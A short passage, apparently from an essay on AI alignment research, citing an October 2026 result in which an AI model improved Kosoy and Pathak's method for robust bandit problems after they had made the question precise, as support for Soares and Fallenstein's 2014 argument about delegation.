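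A result from October 2026 also supports the argument about delegation that Soares and Fallenstein made in 2014. Kosoy and Pathak had defined exactly what a learner in their robust bandit problems should achieve, and an AI model working from their notes then improved their method. The AI could do this because they had already made a vague question about learning from false models precise.
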